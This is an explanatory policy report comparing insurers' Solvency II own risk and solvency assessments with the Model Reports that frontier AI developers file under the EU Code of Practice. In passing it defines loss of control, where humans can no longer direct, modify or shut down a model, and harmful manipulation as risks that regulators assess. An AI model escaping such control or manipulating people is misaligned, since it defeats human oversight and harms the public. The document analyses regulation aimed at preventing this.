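# Insurers' own risk and solvency assessments compared with frontier AI safety and security model reports

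## What are an ORSA report and a Safety and Security Model Report?

An Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) is the process an insurance company uses to assess its own risks and the capital and other means they require. Insurers subject to the European Union's Solvency II Directive must carry out an ORSA and report the results to their national supervisor in an ORSA supervisory report.

In a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report), the developer of a highly capable AI model explains to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, why the model's large-scale risks are acceptable. Model Reports are much newer than ORSA reports. They come from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), which developers may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

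Both documents rest on the idea that a firm knows its own business better than any official does, so the firm makes the first assessment and a public authority reads and questions it. The weakness of this arrangement is that the firm also has the most to lose from an unfavourable answer. Insurance supervisors have worked this way since Solvency II took effect in January 2016, while the AI Office has had enforcement powers over developers only since August 2026. Insurance is therefore an obvious place to look for lessons, but the two regimes differ in legal force and in the harm they guard against, and both differences limit what can carry over.

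### Solvency II and the three questions of Article 45

Insurance customers pay before the insurer does, in life insurance sometimes decades before, and they have no practical way of checking whether the money will still be there. Solvency II (Directive 2009/138/EC) exists for that reason, and practitioners divide its rules into three pillars. Pillar 1 contains the quantitative rules on how an insurer values its assets and liabilities and how much capital it must have. Pillar 2 covers governance, risk management and the supervisor's review of both. Pillar 3 covers reporting to the supervisor and public disclosure. The ORSA belongs to Pillar 2, but it is hard to understand without the Pillar 1 figures.

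Those numbers start with the technical provisions, the value of what the insurer owes its policyholders. This is a probability-weighted estimate of future payments, discounted to today, plus a margin for risk. Most of the insurer's own funds, the capital it may count towards its requirements, consist of its assets minus the technical provisions and other liabilities, plus certain debts that rank behind policyholders in a bankruptcy. Own funds must at least equal the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), which the Directive sets at the level that lets the insurer survive the coming year with 99.5% probability. If L is the loss of own funds over the year, the SCR is the smallest amount x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ 0.995. If the calculation is right, an insurer that held exactly this much would face a loss larger than its capital about once in 200 years. The Minimum Capital Requirement is a second,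 lower floor.

Most insurers calculate the SCR with a standard formula, but some use their own internal model, which the supervisor must approve. The standard formula calculates a charge for each kind of risk, then combines the charges on the assumption that the worst cases will not all happen at once. For example, a hypothetical insurer might have a charge of €60 million for market risk and €50 million for non-life underwriting risk (the risk that claims on motor, property and similar policies exceed what it priced for). The formula prescribes a correlation of 0.25 between the two, so the combined charge is √(60² + 50² + 2 × 0.25 × 60 × 50), or about €87 million, compared with €110 million by simple addition. If the insurer has own funds of €130 million, they cover its requirement about one and a half times, leaving aside operational risk and some adjustments.

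Article 45 of the Directive adds the insurer's own judgement to this calculation. The text appears in EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment*, a page in the rulebook of the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, which coordinates the national supervisors. It obliges the insurer to answer at least three questions:

- What are its overall solvency needs, given its specific risk profile, its approved limits on risk and its business strategy?
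- Does it comply continuously with the capital requirements and with the rules on technical provisions?
- How significantly does its risk profile depart from the assumptions behind the SCR?

An insurer's overall solvency needs may differ from the SCR because the SCR formula omits some risks. For instance, it applies no credit-spread charge to bonds that EU governments issue in their own currency. An insurer that invests mostly in one government's bonds can therefore meet the SCR comfortably and still conclude that it needs more capital or fewer of those bonds. Continuous compliance is more mechanical, but it requires the insurer to meet its requirements between reporting dates as well as on them.

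The question about assumptions is the most demanding. Suppose the invented insurer sells trade credit cover, which pays out when its clients' customers go bankrupt. Recessions cause such bankruptcies and also reduce the value of the insurer's investments. If the true correlation is closer to 0.75 than 0.25, the combined charge is about €103 million, and the standard formula understates the risk by about €16 million. The insurer must find this out itself and tell its supervisor.

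It can do so without triggering an automatic penalty, because Article 45(7) provides that the ORSA shall not serve to calculate a capital requirement. The SCR changes only through separate procedures elsewhere in the Directive. A candid answer is therefore less risky, but a supervisor who reads about the €16 million may well start one of those procedures. An amending directive, (EU) 2025/2, adds questions from January 2027 but keeps these three as the main ones.

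### Which AI models have "systemic risk"

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sets duties according to the type of model and contains nothing like the SCR. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, as the large language models behind chatbots can. Providers, meaning the developers that place these models on the market, have basic duties concerning documentation and copyright. Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have much stricter duties.

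"Systemic risk" has a different meaning in finance, where bank supervisors use it for the danger that one institution's failure will drag down others. The Act's definition, as given in *Article 55* in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the law, is very broad. It covers risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and can spread at scale across the value chain. They must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Carey (2025) argued in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turns uncertainty about these models into a legal category instead of resolving it, so "systemic risk" serves more as a placeholder for what is not yet known than as a concrete threshold.

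Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, keeps the original presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP), or ten trillion trillion elementary calculations. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025), the older models GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all fell into the category.

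A provider may contest the presumption but bears the burden of proof, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It may also have to notify the Commission before training has finished. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of open-source models with systemic risk have the same duties to notify and to ensure safety and security as other providers of such models.

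The people who drafted the Code's safety chapter doubted early on that the number would hold. Their July 2025 statement, which opens Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, says they wrote for about 5 to 15 providers and cites estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or consider measures other than computing power, and to give providers a quick, reliable way to rebut the presumption. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to lighten the load on their own firms.

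The Commission can make the change by delegated act, without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found that as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. If the threshold stays where it is, developers well behind the frontier may start submitting Model Reports, which were not designed for them.

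Article 55 puts four duties on the provider of a model in this category. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that postponed other parts of the Act in 2026, did not change these duties, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* confirms.

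### The Code and its four specified risks

Article 55 is less than a page long, and CSET complained with some justice that it doesn't explain what assessing and mitigating systemic risks means in practice. The Code supplies the detail. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, concerns only models with systemic risk and is the source of the Model Report. A developer that signs this chapter (a Signatory) commits to keeping a Safety and Security Framework, its standing rules for assessing and reducing systemic risk, and to sending the AI Office a Model Report for each model.

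Signatories must look for systemic risks of any kind, and the chapter's examples range from major accidents to threats against democratic processes. However, they must always assess four risks. The first is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, for example by making it easier for people to build such a weapon when they otherwise could not. The second is loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The third is cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model might assist these by finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour through persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

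Like the standard formula in insurance, this fixed list prevents a firm from overlooking an awkward risk, but it contains no numbers. The legislator chose the 99.5% level that every insurer has to meet, whereas each developer defines for itself how much systemic risk is acceptable. CSET saw a partial safeguard in the requirement to define those criteria in advance, because a developer then cannot relax them at will just before a release. The requirement does little, however, about a developer whose criteria were lax from the start.

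### A binding duty and a voluntary code

An EU directive binds the member states, which must each write its content into national law. A German insurer must therefore carry out an ORSA under section 27 of the German Insurance Supervision Act. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies to developers directly, and its Article 55 duties are just as binding. But Article 55 does not mention a Model Report, which exists only in the voluntary Code.

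A developer that doesn't sign the Code still owes all four duties. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the European Commission to assess, and the Commission's list of documents that providers should submit includes a report from non-signatories on how they intend to comply. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties by demanding documents, running its own evaluations, ordering corrective steps and imposing fines.

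Signing the Code gives a developer a smaller legal benefit than some early accounts suggested. Article 55(2) of the Act grants a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will presume a provider complies with the Act, only to providers that follow a harmonised standard, a technical norm that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. CSET wrote that the Code also offers this presumption. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, distinguishes the Code from a harmonised standard and adds that the Commission has not yet requested any standard for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and signatories can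 expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than other developers.

Most of the large Western developers have accepted that offer. In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is still not on the list. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on it either. The number of signatories is a poor guide to the number of Model Reports, because a company can sign the Code without having any model with systemic risk, and the Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers.

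As a result, two developers with equally capable models may give the AI Office quite different documents, one in the Code's format and the other in a format the developer chose. Insurers in the same market, by contrast, must give their supervisor the same kind of report, whatever they think of the rules.

### Policyholders and the public

The main aim of supervision under Solvency II is to protect policyholders and beneficiaries from an insurer failing to pay what it promised. Such a failure can ruin a family that depends on an annuity, but the harm is financial, it falls on people who have a contract with the insurer, and the policies roughly limit its size. Capital is therefore a sensible remedy. If claims are worse than expected, the insurer's own funds absorb the difference, and policyholders may never notice.

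Someone who falls ill in an outbreak that an AI model helped to cause has probably never dealt with the model's developer. The systemic risks described in the Code are very different from an unpaid insurance claim. They can materialise faster than anyone can respond, a handful of people can trigger them, and the damage may be permanent. A developer with a large cash reserve could compensate some victims afterwards, but the reserve would not stop the outbreak, which is why the chapter covers safeguards on the model and has no capital requirement.

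The contrast is not sharp. The collapse of a large insurer can hurt people who never bought a policy from it, and the Code includes economic security among the interests that a model may endanger. But the contrast still explains much about the two documents. An insurer can express its overall solvency needs in euros and compare them with the funds it has. A developer has no common unit for adding the risk of manipulation to the risk of a biological attack, and nothing in its accounts to compare with the total.

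### Earlier proposals to borrow from financial supervision

The idea that AI could learn from finance is older than the Code. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* recommended that technology companies learn from the financial sector's record in risk management, a month after the heads of seven American AI firms agreed at the White House to regulate themselves. Verdict reported that Pablo Hernández de Cos, then governor of the Bank of Spain and chair of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, called on world leaders to use financial regulation as a blueprint for AI. Both appeals relied on a general resemblance between finance and AI. That resemblance is not enough to show which of finance's many instruments would work.

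*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (July 2026) makes a more exact proposal. It compares AI governance today to banking regulation before the 2008 crisis and identifies two gaps. Discovering a risk does not ensure that anyone acts on it, and reviewing models one at a time can miss risks that build up across the whole sector at once. The paper proposes a remedy with two layers. One is a reporting pipeline that carries a warning from whoever finds a problem, through a coordinator, to those who can defend against it. The other is a set of calibrated buffers modelled on Basel III, the post-crisis rules on bank capital and liquidity.

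The proposal covers AI that developers use internally for research, testing and production, not the products they release. It is a specification for others to criticise and pilot, so there is no evidence yet on how it would perform. The complaint about reviewing models one at a time applies to the Model Report. It also applies to much of the ORSA, because an insurer that studies its own balance sheet may not see that its competitors have all bought the same assets.

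*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a scheme in which AI developers would have to buy cover against catastrophes, and their insurers would act as private regulators with a financial interest in preventing losses. The case for it rests partly on "judgment-proofness", meaning that a firm that could never pay for the worst damage it might cause has too little reason to avoid it. Developers would be the insurers' customers in this scheme, whereas a comparison with the ORSA puts them in the insurer's position, as the firm that has to account for itself to a public supervisor.

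A search found no published work that compares the ORSA directly with the Model Report, so the comparison here is this report's own. Insurance supervisors have given some reason to think that the ORSA is among the parts of their regime that are easier to transfer. *Thematic note on how to build a risk based solvency RBS regime* (2026), from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), explains how authorities can use the ORSA as the basis for introducing risk-based solvency rules, and builds on guidance for emerging and developing economies. This approach lets firms learn to assess themselves before the full set of capital rules is in place. AI regulation in Europe is at roughly that early stage, with self-assessment under way but no common measure of risk. It is much less certain that such a measure can follow for AI than for insurance, because actuaries calibrate the SCR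 on long records of claims and market prices, and nobody has a comparable record for loss of control.

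## Which insurer document corresponds to which AI document?

EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment* (2015) list four documents that an insurer needs, at a minimum, for its ORSA: a policy, a record of each assessment, an internal report and a supervisory report. The insurer has to send only the supervisory report to its supervisor. A developer that has signed the Code has rough counterparts to three of the four. Its Framework resembles the policy, the documentation it keeps under Measure 10.1 resembles the record, and its Model Report resembles the supervisory report. Nothing in the Code closely matches the internal report.

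EIOPA's guidelines add working detail to a short legal text, much as the Code does. They are not law in the way the Solvency II Directive is. EIOPA addresses them to the national supervisors, who must make every effort to comply and tell EIOPA whether they will. If a supervisor doesn't answer within two months, EIOPA counts it as non-compliant. An insurer whose supervisor has adopted the guidelines cannot opt out, whereas a developer can decline to sign the Code.

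### The four ORSA documents

The policy contains the standing rules for every ORSA the insurer carries out. It describes the procedures, the data quality standards, how often the assessment takes place and which tests the insurer will run. In a stress test, the insurer works out what a bad event, such as a deep recession, would do to its finances. In a reverse stress test, it starts from its own failure and works back to the events that could cause it. The policy also explains how the insurer's risks relate to the limits it has set on them and to its overall solvency needs.

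The record is the working file of a single ORSA, and it has to be detailed enough for a qualified outsider to evaluate the assessment. EIOPA lists twelve items for it to cover. For the invented trade credit insurer in the previous section, the record would justify the higher correlation the insurer assumes between its two main risks and explain how uncertain that figure is. It would also contain the stress tests, an amount or range for overall solvency needs over one year and a longer period, any plans to raise capital, and an account of how the board challenged the work.

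The internal report gives relevant staff at least the board-approved results and conclusions, in enough detail to act on. For example, someone designing new trade credit policies would learn from it that the trade credit business uses more capital than the standard formula implies.

The supervisory report has its own legal basis in Article 306 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35, which contains the Commission's detailed rules under the Directive. In its original wording, Article 306 requires four things:

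- the results of the ORSA, with the insurer's conclusions from them
- the methods and main assumptions
- the overall solvency needs, compared with the regulatory capital requirements and the insurer's own funds
- the extent to which the SCR calculation fails to reflect the insurer's quantifiable risks, with a figure if the gap is significant

The supervisor would therefore see the invented insurer's overall solvency needs beside its SCR and own funds, and would learn that the correlation assumption accounts for the €16 million gap.

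These four documents need not be separate files. The insurer may refer to papers it already has, and it may submit the internal report as the supervisory report if the level of detail suits both readers. EIOPA warns that an insurer does not meet its obligation just by producing a report or filling in templates.

### The developer's documents

The Framework is the closest match to the ORSA policy. Under the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, it specifies when during a model's life the developer will run lighter tests, what safeguards the developer will need as models become more capable, and who is responsible for what. Like the policy, it applies to successive assessments.

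Several companies had documents of this kind before the Code existed. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three started from the same basic structure, in which the company names a dangerous capability, defines a level at which it becomes a serious concern, tests its models for it, and plans safeguards for models that reach that level.

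The companies' frameworks differ in their categories and labels. OpenAI's version of April 2025 has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind calls its levels Critical Capability Levels, and in September 2025 it added one for harmful manipulation. Anthropic long tied its capability thresholds to packages of safeguards called "AI Safety Levels", a name that resembles laboratory biosafety levels. It has since rewritten its policy and added Risk Reports, which are closer to the Model Report than to the Framework.

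A company's published policy may not meet the Code's requirements for a Framework. OpenAI's April 2025 policy stopped tracking persuasion as a category, but the Code requires measurable levels for all four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. A signatory whose policy omits one of these risks has to add it somewhere, so the AI Office may receive a fuller document than the published one.

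Even so, developers already had some relevant practices when the Code was written. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, compared the third draft of the safety chapter with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the draft's measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They did not claim that this amounted to legal compliance. The draft later changed, and some of the companies have since revised their policies, so the July 2025 result is better evidence of where developers started than of how well they meet the final Code.

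Measure 10.1 covers the records behind the reports. The developer must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations, and retain them for at least ten years after the model's release. It must also keep track of its processes, its key decisions and its reasons for choosing particular methods.

However, the developer does not have to keep this second group of information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. An insurer must document each ORSA separately, with its assumptions and the reasons for them. A file that a developer assembles after an incident could contain the same facts, but it would be harder to tell what information the people who approved the release had at the time.

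The match is weakest for the internal report. An insurer is expected to circulate the findings of its assessment among the staff whose work affects the risk. The Code requires developers to give people responsible for systemic risk access to information and knowledge, and it lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as leaders explaining the Framework's rules to staff. But no measure obliges a developer to circulate the findings of a Model Report among the engineers and product managers whose work affects the risk. Many developers probably do so anyway, at least in part.

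The table shows which documents correspond. Insurers approve their risk limits separately from the ORSA policy, while developers put theirs in the Framework.

| Insurer | AI developer | What they share | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORSA policy | Framework, including company versions such as the Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework and Frontier Safety Framework | Standing rules for assessing risk | The Framework also defines acceptable risk |
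| Risk tolerance limits | Systemic risk tiers and other acceptance criteria in the Framework | The firm's own limits on risk | Insurers must also meet a legal capital requirement |
| Record of each ORSA | Documentation under Measure 10.1 | Evidence behind the assessment | The developer may compile part of it on request |
| Internal report | No single document | Informing people inside the firm | The Code does not require developers to circulate results to staff |
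| ORSA supervisory report | Model Report | The firm's account of its risks to a public authority | The Model Report justifies a decision to proceed and contains test samples, but no capital figure |

### Tolerance limits, tiers and the safety margin

A risk tolerance limit is a ceiling an insurer sets on its own exposure. The invented insurer might decide, for example, that its trade credit business must never lose more than a fifth of the insurer's own funds in a severe recession. Insurers normally set these limits in their wider risk management strategy. EIOPA assumes that the limits exist before the ORSA begins, and the ORSA policy only has to describe how they relate to the insurer's risks and solvency needs.

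The Framework contains both the limits and the method of assessment. For each of the four specified risks, the developer must define systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. For other systemic risks, the developer may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. The developer must also explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound.

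The developer must also add a safety margin, because a test result can understate the danger. Suppose a developer sets a tier at the point where people without laboratory training, helped by the model, complete 50% of the steps in a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure. With a new model, they complete 42%. But the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, and users may later connect it to better tools. If the developer thinks these effects could add 10 percentage points, it should treat the model as having reached the tier and apply the stricter safeguards, whereas an allowance of only 5 points would leave the model below the tier.

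The Code requires a margin that is "appropriate" for the risk and takes account of uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessment itself and the effectiveness of the safeguards. It doesn't say how large the margin should be, so two careful developers could get the same test result and make opposite decisions.

Insurance has only a small advantage in protecting against a firm that bends its limits to fit its results. An insurer's limits are in a different document from its method, but the same board is responsible for both. Changing the limits also leaves a trace in both regimes. EIOPA gives a major amendment to tolerance limits as an example of a change that can call for a new ORSA, and a developer that updates its Framework must add a changelog explaining how and why it changed.

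The Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) protects policyholders more than the separation of documents does. An insurer with generous tolerance limits must still hold the capital required by law. If a developer's tiers are too generous, the AI Office can argue that its Framework fails the Code's requirement to be state-of-the-art, but the Office has no public number to cite.

### What goes into each report

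Article 306 is a short list, while the Code's requirements for the Model Report, in Measures 7.1 to 7.5, run to several pages. This is partly because a supervisor already knows what an insurance policy is and gets the insurer's accounts through other reports, while the AI Office has to learn about the product from the Model Report.

Measure 7.1 therefore starts with a description of the model, including its architecture, training, capabilities and usual behaviour. The developer also says how people use the model and whether the model helps to build or test other models. The developer must specify how it intends the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a user types anything).

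The developer makes its main argument under Measure 7.2, where it justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, explains how it decided to proceed, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. That list resembles a reverse stress test, because both work backwards from the failure of a favourable conclusion to its possible causes. The decision to proceed has no equivalent in Article 306, which requires the insurer to draw conclusions about its solvency but not to justify the launch of a particular product.

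Measure 7.3 covers the evidence and requires the developer to compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities. The developer must also describe the limitations of its safeguards. Insurers do something similar with reinsurance, the insurance they buy for themselves. They must check whether the contract really transfers the risk, and count the risk as their own if it doesn't.

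The Model Report must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In insurance, this kind of detail belongs in the record, which stays with the firm unless the supervisor asks for it. The Model Report therefore combines a supervisory report with part of the working file, and the AI Office can check some of the evidence without requesting it.

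Five samples reveal little about rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 100, the chance that five random samples include such a run is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring developers to include any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and to provide many more random samples if the AI Office asks.

Under Measure 7.4, the developer attaches available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or explains why no outside evaluator took part. Measure 7.5 has less of a counterpart in an ORSA. Under it, the developer reports changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new architecture that makes models much more capable, or a model whose written reasoning is harder for humans to read. This part of the Model Report also helps the AI Office keep up with the technology, whereas an insurer's report is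 about the insurer.

The ORSA supervisory report includes a comparison with an official measure, which the Model Report lacks. The insurer has to say where the SCR calculation does not accurately reflect its risks, while the developer mostly measures its model against a Framework it wrote itself.

### Capital and the missing common unit

Some risks in an ORSA aren't expressed in euros. EIOPA asks the insurer to quantify its capital needs and describe the other means it will use to manage its risks, and the assessment has to include risks that are hard to measure, such as damage to the insurer's reputation. The insurer may also manage a measurable risk by other means instead of holding capital against it. Parts of an ORSA can therefore depend on judgement as much as a Model Report does.

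An insurer's overall solvency needs can differ from its SCR even if the standard formula fits its risks perfectly. The insurer may aim for a higher level of confidence than the 99.5% behind the SCR because it wants a high credit rating, or it may plan over five years instead of one. EIOPA warns that the two amounts are not readily comparable. Subtracting one from the other is therefore unlikely to reveal a flaw in the formula's assumptions, so the insurer has to examine the assumptions themselves.

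Capital provides a budget that different risks share. The trade credit insurer can sell some of the shares it holds and use the capital this releases to support more trade credit policies. It can also choose its own correlations for combining the risks, if it can justify them.

A developer must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but under the Code it can use scores, matrices, probability distributions or other formats, with or without numbers. For example, a Model Report could rate manipulation as "moderate" and biological risk as "unlikely" with "high" impact, but give cyber offence a 1–2% chance of causing €1–5 billion of damage. The cyber estimate implies an expected loss of between €10 million and €100 million, a tenfold range. The other two ratings have no numbers, so they can't be added to it.

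The Code still requires the developer to decide whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, as well as each risk on its own. Because the risks have no common unit, the developer has to justify the overall decision with a reasoned argument. One advantage is that each risk has to pass separately, so a good result on manipulation cannot offset a bad one on biological weapons. The disadvantage is that several risks may each fall just short of a tier, and the developer cannot calculate whether they are acceptable together.

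### What the public can read

The full report is not published under either regime. Insurers publish a solvency and financial condition report, which gives the SCR and own funds and, under the 2015 rules, describes how the insurer carries out its ORSA. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025) streamlines that report's contents, and EIOPA's *Final Report on revised Guidelines on reporting and disclosure* (2026) updates the matching guidelines from 30 January 2027. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, AI developers publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and they need not publish a Model Report summary for a model that qualifies as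 similarly safe or safer than an earlier one. The public can therefore compare two insurers' capital more easily than two models' safety. However, a developer's summary must describe the results of its risk assessment, while an insurer can explain how its ORSA works and keep most of the findings private.

### The 2026 plan to shorten the ORSA guidelines

In April 2026, EIOPA (2026) opened a consultation on shortening 13 sets of Solvency II guidelines, including the ORSA set, by at least 25% where possible. According to *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), a summary for Europe's actuarial association, EIOPA proposed deleting about 83 of the 294 guidelines in these sets, including some on the ORSA. EIOPA's reasons for deletion were that the revised law already covers the point or that firms and supervisors have made it part of their normal practice.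 Neither EIOPA's announcement nor the actuaries' summary identifies by number the ORSA guidelines proposed for deletion.

Few of the objections concerned the ORSA. Insurance Europe's *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026), the industry federation's response, asks EIOPA to keep the link between the ORSA and strategic decisions clear. It also points out that deleting a guideline saves insurers little work if the same requirement remains in the law. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) contains no written comment on the ORSA guidelines, but it rejects the general argument that guidelines can be deleted once they describe normal practice. It argues that a practice may be well established because a guideline exists, and may fade once the guideline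 is gone and the staff who remember it have left.

EIOPA does not appear to have published final ORSA guidelines by early October 2026. XBRL International's *EIOPA completes Solvency II Review mandate* (2026) lists eight instruments that EIOPA issued on 15 July, and the ORSA guidelines are not among them. *Da simplificação à governação da capacidade* (Anjos, 2026) cites a 28 September update in which EIOPA said it had reviewed 25 sets of guidelines and shortened them by about a third, but this doesn't show whether the ORSA guidelines are final. *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2026), from the law firm Dillon Eustace, says that the shortened guidelines will apply from 30 January 2027 and that EIOPA does not intend them to lower supervisory expectations.

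The cuts could affect the four documents differently. The supervisory report would survive the loss of any guideline, because Article 306 requires it. The policy is fairly secure too, because EIOPA derives it from the Directive's requirement for a written risk management policy. The record and the internal report depend more on the guidelines. When EIOPA first consulted on the guidelines in 2014, respondents complained that EU law did not prescribe the documentation EIOPA wanted, and EIOPA replied that good documentation was part of the general rules on governance. It could give the same answer now, but without a written guideline, supervisors in different countries may disagree about how much of an ORSA an insurer has to write down.

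## Is the whole firm assessed, or one model?

An ORSA covers everything an insurer does, while a Model Report covers one AI model and its versions. Neither scope is simply better, because assessing the whole company is the only way to see some dangers but makes others easier to overlook.

### The whole insurer

The insurer has to consider every material risk, measurable or not. According to EIOPA, that includes risks from all its assets and liabilities, from arrangements that don't appear on its balance sheet, and from weaknesses in its governance. The people who price property policies and those who choose investments therefore contribute to the same assessment.

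Suppose an insurer needs €30 million of capital for its property business and €40 million for its trade credit business. If the two businesses' risks are uncorrelated, the firm needs √(30² + 40²), or €50 million, in total rather than €70 million. Assessing each business separately would miss this €20 million saving from diversification.

Assessing the whole firm can also reveal concentrations of risk. For example, the same insurer might cover a car-parts manufacturer's factory against fire for €10 million, cover the manufacturer's suppliers against unpaid bills for €8 million, and own €7 million of the manufacturer's bonds. Each exposure is within its department's limit of €10 million per client, so separate reviews of the three departments would approve them all. But a fire that bankrupted the manufacturer and made its bonds worthless would cost the insurer €25 million, half of the capital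 it thought it needed. The case would also cast doubt on the zero correlation, because a single fire would cause losses in both lines of business.

### Insurance groups

Many insurers belong to a group, and the parent company must also carry out a group ORSA. It covers the material risks from every company in the group, including unregulated companies and insurers outside the EU, which don't have to carry out their own ORSA under Solvency II. EIOPA also asks the group to consider risks that arise from its structure, such as trouble spreading from one company to another, or companies depending on each other's loans or reinsurance.

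The group also has to consider whether it can move capital to where it is needed. If one subsidiary has €30 million more than it needs and a sister company abroad is €20 million short, the group has a combined surplus of €10 million. But the first subsidiary can't cover the shortfall if the law in its country prevents the transfer.

Each insurance subsidiary in the EU carries out its own ORSA, in which it considers any group risks that could seriously affect it. With supervisory approval, the group can report its own assessment and those of some or all subsidiaries in a single ORSA document, but every subsidiary included must still answer the three questions in Article 45. The group must tell the group supervisor which subsidiaries it has included and why, and how their boards took part. The results for each subsidiary must remain identifiable, because different national supervisors need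 to review them.

### One model and its versions

The Code requires developers to assess risk by model, but one model can include several versions. Under the Code's glossary, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, a risk assessment has to consider all the versions that together make up the model's systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A developer that sells a chatbot version and a coding version, and gives its testers a third version that doesn't refuse requests, may have to assess all three as one model.

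A developer can also write one report for several models if readers couldn't understand the assessment of one without the others. This might apply when a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, or uses one model to monitor another. Unlike an insurance group, the developer doesn't need approval for a joint report. The Code doesn't explicitly require the developer to keep each model's results separable, although the AI Office would struggle to review the models otherwise. It also doesn't require the developer to estimate the models' combined risk.

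### Similarly safe or safer models

Developers often release models that are smaller or cheaper than ones they already sell. Appendix 2 of the Code reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a new model could qualify for reduced work on manipulation but not on cyber offence.

To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur. The model's scores on short benchmarks, both for general ability and for abilities relevant to the risk, must be no higher than the reference model's, though the developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not know of any difference in the model's capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise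 the risk. Where the developer is uncertain about the scores or the reference model, it must allow a sufficiently wide safety margin.

The reference model must normally have completed a full assessment, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. The Code makes an exception for models that were on the market before its publication in July 2025. The developer must still have enough information about such a model and no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer could therefore justify lighter treatment for a new model by comparing it with an older one that nobody has assessed to the same standard.

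If the new model qualifies on a given risk, the developer doesn't have to involve independent external evaluators for that risk before release or give them free access afterwards. It must still write a Model Report and justify the comparison with the reference model there. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

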